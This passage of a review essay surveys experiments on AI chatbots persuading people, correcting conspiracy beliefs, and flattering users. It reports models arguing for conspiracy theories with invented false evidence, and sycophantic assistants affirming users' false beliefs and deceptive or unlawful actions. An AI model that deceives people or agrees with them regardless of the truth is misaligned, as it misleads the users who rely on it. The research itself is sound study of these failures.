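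The most likely reasons for the gap seem to be the instruction to hide the chatbot's aim and the small size of the conspiracy experiment. The type of belief is also a plausible reason. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same chatbot correct a factual error for some people and argue for a policy with others. Each person would see no notice, a plain statement of the chatbot's aim, or a statement of the aim and the instruction to hide it. If the plain statement barely reduced persuasion on either subject, concealment would be the main problem.

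### Blunt and polite chatbots

An assistant's tone is easier to change than its reputation. Cox and colleagues had 158 Americans imagine that they were about to ignore good advice, for example by ordering fast food despite high blood pressure or by not voting. A chatbot based on GPT-4o then replied in one of three styles. In the direct style, it gave a command, such as "You should not use a hosepipe". In the polite style, it made a suggestion and left the choice open. In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, it let disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, with many uses of "um" and "uh".

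| Average, 1 to 7 unless marked | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that described a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness lowered anger and the feeling of threat, and people found it the most persuasive style. One person who was given a command wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing its advice was correct, almost a textbook case of reactance. But many people found the polite chatbot bland or scripted, and one expected to forget what it had said. The third chatbot's slips and hesitations made it seem funnier and more human, although some people thought it was rude.

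The commands and polite suggestions differed in content as well as tone. The commands usually gave no reasons, while some of the polite suggestions mentioned that the alternative was healthier or better for the planet. People may resist an unexplained order partly because it lacks an explanation. The test for changes of plan also treated each participant's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

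No participant had to give up a meal they actually wanted or a belief they actually held. Imagined reactions may be milder than real ones, or participants may have exaggerated how much a single rude sentence would bother them. Average anger scores were low even for the commands, so the experiment is better evidence of which tone people prefer than of blunt chatbots making people furious.

The experiments with real beliefs suggest that tone matters less when the AI has good evidence. In the conspiracy dialogues, less rapport and shorter replies did not weaken the effect, and Boissin and colleagues found no benefit from a more human-like style. But all these chatbots gave reasons rather than simply ordering people to change their minds, so the results don't show that a rude assistant would be just as effective.

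Respect may still help in arguments about politics. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* found that a respectful tone made people more open to other views, as did responding with evidence instead of emotion. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots oppose the most polarised views of 1,035 people in two live experiments. People's positions became less polarised on average, so open disagreement did not generally make them more extreme.

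An assistant can also be direct without sounding as if it is giving an order. Cox and colleagues describe research by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request was followed by a reminder that the person was free to decide. People found this less threatening than a direct request alone or a polite request, and more of them complied. An assistant could state plainly that a claim is false, explain why, and acknowledge that the user will make up their own mind. The acknowledgment adds only one sentence, but none of these chatbot experiments tested whether it helps with a firmly held belief.

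### Refusing the conversation

People can resist an AI by arguing with it or by never talking to it. Most of the experiments above measure only the first kind of resistance, because they paid people to have the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of chat before people could continue. People who knew the chatbot's aim wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, an average of 3.4 versus 3.0. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a card about the AI left before starting the chat, but someone at home who got the same message from a campaign could close it.

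The same two researchers studied how people feel about such an invitation in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held a different position and wanted to discuss it with them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human or an AI.

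The table shows how much persuasion and AI changed the average answer on a 7-point scale. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (n.s.) / −0.23 | +0.02 (n.s.) / −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
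| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

Persuasive intent made people feel their freedom was under threat far more than the use of AI did, as reactance theory would predict. People seem to object to AI more because they find it improper, since using it lowered the outreach's acceptability about as much as trying to persuade people did. An AI that tried to persuade people got no extra penalty on top of the two separate ones, although the researchers had expected one. In Britain, some of the combined penalties were smaller than the sum of the two.

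The penalty for AI was often largest when the campaign's only aim was to inform people, so an organisation that uses a chatbot for debiasing can't avoid the penalty by promising that it will stick to the facts. But the survey covered only campaigns that disagreed with the person on an issue they cared about, so the penalties may be smaller when someone asks their usual assistant a question.

Using an AI did not make people less willing to take part. That may be because few already wanted to talk to an opposing campaign, as average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also point out that a campaign could see many people start a conversation and miss the damage to its reputation. Since everyone answered questions about a description, the survey can't show how many would have accepted a real invitation.

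Refusal can change which approach does the most good. For a group of people who are offered a conversation:

average change = share who take part × average change among those who take part

Suppose a forceful chatbot changes its users' belief by 12 points but only 20% of people agree to use it, while a gentler one changes belief by 6 points and 50% agree. Across everyone offered a chatbot, the average change is 2.4 points for the forceful one and 3 for the gentler one. An experiment that made everyone take part would wrongly favor the forceful one. These numbers are invented, but many people dropped out of BIT's trial when they had to use an AI, which shows that the share who take part can vary a lot.

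Some people may find an AI easier to talk to than a person. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5% of participants dropped out under the expert label and 42.7% under the AI label. In the outreach survey, British people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the idea of an AI than to a human campaigner. The difference was not statistically clear in the United States, but the British result suggests that an assistant might reach some people who would refuse to argue with a person.

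## From experiments to everyday assistants

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model which side to argue and pay people to stay for the conversation. In everyday use, an assistant isn't told which of its users' beliefs are false, and users can leave at any time.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracies, whose effects on social media posts appear above, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI dialogues favour the truth by themselves. If they did, it would matter less who wrote the instructions. In the four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory.

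When standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. A version without the usual safeguards did much the same. There was no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but people who start near the middle of the scale shouldn't drift far on their own.

The fourth experiment used four newer models. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each one to argue for the theory.

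| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief in it fell. The other three models raised belief about as much as they lowered it when arguing the other side (17 to 25 points). A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most of these developers had not.

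People did not reliably penalise the AI for misleading them. According to the paper's abstract, participants found the AI more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and trusted AI more afterwards. But according to one sentence in the results, which pools all four experiments, participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued against the theories. Even if that sentence is correct, the difference is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, too small for a user to recognise as a sign that something is wrong.

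The harm was reversible, at least right away. People who had heard the AI argue for a theory were warned that it might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief in the theory typically ended up lower than it had started. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would get neither the warning nor a second model with the transcript.

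In the third experiment, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. It failed to promote the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's. The instruction did not measurably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

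This asymmetry is the best evidence here that an honest model favours the truth. But it comes from comparing separate experiments, not from randomly assigning people to one instruction or the other. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, but age did not predict how much people changed their views, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

As the 64% that remained shows, accuracy rules can't stop a model from misleading people by choosing which true statements to include. For example, NASA did erase its original recordings of the first moon landing, but an AI that mentions this and leaves out the surviving copies of the broadcast gives a false impression. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by an average of 5 to 12 points. Checking claims one at a time, as the fact-checker did for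 the 2024 dialogues, therefore can't establish that the whole argument is fair.

### Assistants that agree with their users

People are much more likely to encounter an assistant that agrees with them too readily than one instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, which few will encounter. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people often like agreement.

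Sycophancy is common in AI assistants, and a sycophantic assistant will leave many false beliefs uncorrected. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when users stated an incorrect belief in a simple form such as "I believe the answer is X", models agreed 64% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 95% across seven model families.

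Whether it also makes people worse judges is harder to establish. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that participants in the first experiment, on gun control, talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions or to a version that validated their views, questioned their views, or discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

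The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the reverse. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and considered them unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A developer who removed the compliments but didn't change the choice of facts would therefore leave most of the effect on attitudes in place.

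Those chatbots were told to agree, however, and ordinary models had different effects. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje's team found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. They raise a related problem with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which 2,405 people became less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after one exchange with an agreeable AI. The experiments compared that AI with one told not to be agreeable, so they can't show whether people would have behaved better without consulting any AI.

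#### Why agreement can mislead a careful person

Sycophancy could do harm without any flattery and without any bias in the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what the user has already seen and *d*₁ is a new example. The formula leads the user toward the truth if the new example comes from the world. But a sycophantic chatbot picks one that fits the user's guess, and the user treats it as independent evidence.

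Suppose two explanations, A and B, seem equally likely, and half of users guess each. A new example favours A 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. If the chatbot draws its example as though each user's guess were true, average confidence in that guess rises from 50% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Both groups become more confident on average, although one group is wrong. If A is true and the chatbot uses real examples instead, belief in A rises to 68% on average among all users, including those who guessed B.

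The effect can build up over a long conversation. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model in which the user responds to each affirmation with a bolder version of the idea, which the AI then affirms.

Batista and Griffiths then tested their prediction on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and how sure they were, then received new sequences from GPT-5.1 and guessed again. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". A sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so seeing it doesn't help participants work out which is right.

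| Sequences supplied by the AI | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic validation, free choice of sequences | 11.8% |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

People who used the default model did no better than those whose AI was set up to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose about as much. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if all the dropouts had failed, that group's success rate would still have been roughly a quarter.

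In the second row, contradicting people worked only about half as well as showing them an unselected sample. A sequence chosen to contradict "increases by two" might be 2, 8, 14, which rules out that guess but still suggests that the numbers must rise in equal steps. An assistant that always takes the opposite side to counter bias also selects evidence based on what the user believes.

The puzzle experiment had no group that worked without AI, so the 5.9% doesn't show that GPT-5.1 made people do worse than they would have alone. The AI also had only number sequences to contribute, whereas on most real questions, an assistant knows things the user doesn't.

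#### Agreeable and still informative

Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary advice on 1,500 people and 30 decisions, including dividing an investment portfolio, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning on each task, then decided either on their own or after talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot merely reinforced people's leanings, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

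The chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in every task. But people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

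Their explanation is that even a slanted reply contains considerations the user had missed. Someone who has thought only of reasons to buy a share will still learn something about selling from a reply that gives five reasons to buy and three to sell. Sycophancy did weaken the effect, since a version instructed to be more agreeable brought people together less. But even that version did not push them further apart than having no chat at all.

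Confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks without one. The gain in accuracy justified some of the increase, but there is no way to tell whether greater confidence is justified in matters of taste or values.

Rathje's participants preferred agreeable chatbots to argumentative ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found an extra-agreeable chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Both results can be true if people dislike having an AI argue with them but don't want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

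### Correction without instructions

An assistant that leans toward the user's view may still correct a factual error. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a model told to assess the claims lowered belief as much as one told to persuade, so the instruction to persuade isn't essential. But that model was still given the person's theory and told to evaluate it, unlike an ordinary assistant.

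The best test of ordinary assistants comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 British adults rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the topics with either a search engine or an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

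On the topics they had researched, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less, so they got better at telling them apart rather than just becoming more skeptical. Chatbots and search engines worked about equally well (difference 0.02, interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result for crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

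In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed. The instruction had no detectable effect on what people learned. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Rathje and colleagues, unless the difference between the tasks explains it. People checking a factual statement may ask questions with factual answers, while people discussing gun control state opinions that the chatbot can support with selected facts.

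These participants looked up the topics because researchers asked them to. Someone who is sure a vaccine is dangerous has no reason to look up whether it is, and may ask only where to get an exemption. Their question is based on the false belief, so the assistant has to decide whether to mention it.

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chat systems neutral questions and leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", about nine conspiracy theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). The safeguards varied greatly between systems and theories. They were most developed where a bad answer would look racist, and on national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. Companies have since updated all of these products, so the details are out of date. But the unevenness suggests that the companies were protecting themselves from particular embarrassments and had no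 general policy on correcting false beliefs.

### People who come on their own

The public DebunkBot website removed the payment but kept the instruction to persuade. Most visitors came because of news coverage of the 2024 article. Dollman, whose figures on visitors' education and politics are given earlier, says the site invited them to test their beliefs against an AI and see whether they would change their minds. He found this slightly antagonistic because a visitor could feel that changing their mind meant losing.

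Among visitors who wrote at least a sentence or so about their theory, the AI judged that 44% had not described a conspiracy theory, and two thirds of these people continued anyway. The most popular topics were September 11 and the Kennedy assassination, but over a thousand people entered the flat Earth theory, and some claimed to believe the well-known joke that birds aren't real.

Sixty-one percent of visitors ended up less certain, but there was no control group to compare them with. Many of them may have started at 100, where their answer could only stay the same or go down. The most common pattern, at 9% of the sample, was to answer 100 both times. Another 3% answered 50 both times, and some of them may never have touched the slider, which started at 50.

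The transcripts also suggest that visitors' attention faded because they weren't paid. Most of the AI's messages were longer than 400 words, while most of the visitors' were under 50, and many visitors' last messages were just "thanks" or "bye". Paid participants may write briefly too, but payment gives them a reason to read to the end.

Conspiracy believers who won't seek out a chatbot could be offered one. According to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested showing a chatbot to people who search for terms related to conspiracy theories. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, replied that such chatbots would become the subject of new conspiracy theories and scare off the people they were meant for.

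Many people on the social network X already ask an AI to check facts without any researcher's encouragement, by tagging Grok or Perplexity in a reply to a post and asking whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. An AI may therefore reach people whom a university's debunking website does not, if it has a reputation for being on their side.

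The answers were informative but uneven. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one called it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time.

In a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, conducted outside X, Renault and colleagues found that reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. When participants knew that Grok had written the check, their response depended on their political party. The experiment didn't measure how the fact-checks affected the people who tagged the bots on X. Many of them were probably questioning someone else's post, which requires much less willingness to be wrong than asking an AI to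 check their own claims.

### Whether to challenge a belief unasked

Few people object to an assistant that corrects users who ask whether something is true. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should correct a user who wants something else, such as help with a speech that relies on a false claim.

Those who put accuracy first can argue that an assistant has no neutral option. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, an assistant that supplies material to fit a user's belief makes the user more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. Rathje and colleagues fear that people's preference for such assistants will create echo chambers. Costello and colleagues concluded from their experiments on promoting conspiracies that developers must deliberately design models to favour accurate beliefs, because most models don't do so by default.

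The case for restraint starts with how a correction affects the person. Wardle and colleagues worry that people will defer to a machine's apparent authority instead of evaluating its claims, and that this deference would count as successful persuasion in a trial. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that people who had been corrected were no better at judging new claims on their own, which gives some support to this worry. The philosopher M Dentith, cited by FitzGerald and colleagues, objects that debunking is often done without empathy for what may be genuine concerns and can alienate the communities it is meant to reach.

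FitzGerald and colleagues add that a chatbot that bluntly shuts down questions about the theory may do nearly as much damage as one that endorses it. They base this partly on the backfire effect, which later experiments have mostly failed to find. Their argument for a more sympathetic reply doesn't depend on that effect, because a user who is refused learns nothing about why the theory is wrong and may go to a source that will discuss it.

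None of these critics argues that an assistant should help spread a claim it has good reason to think is false. They object mainly to persuasion, where an AI sets out to change someone's mind and keeps going until it succeeds. Their objections apply much less to an assistant that points out the problem and explains the evidence. Since instructing an assistant to persuade adds little, leaving out that instruction could address the autonomy objection with little loss of accuracy.

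The power this gives developers is harder to deal with. Users can't see an assistant's instructions, and three of the four newer models in the 2026 experiments produced arguments for conspiracy theories when instructed to. People who get used to unrequested corrections will also get them from companies or governments that want to mislead them. Telling users what the assistant is meant to do would help, though it may make the corrections less persuasive.

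For the user with the speech, an assistant could say once that the claim is false, give the main reason, and let them decide what to do next. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message had most of the effect of a full dialogue, so repeating the point would probably annoy the user more than it would improve their accuracy. This approach is easier to defend for the moon landing than for a shooting earlier in the week. The assistant may know less than the user about the shooting, and should explain what nobody has established yet.
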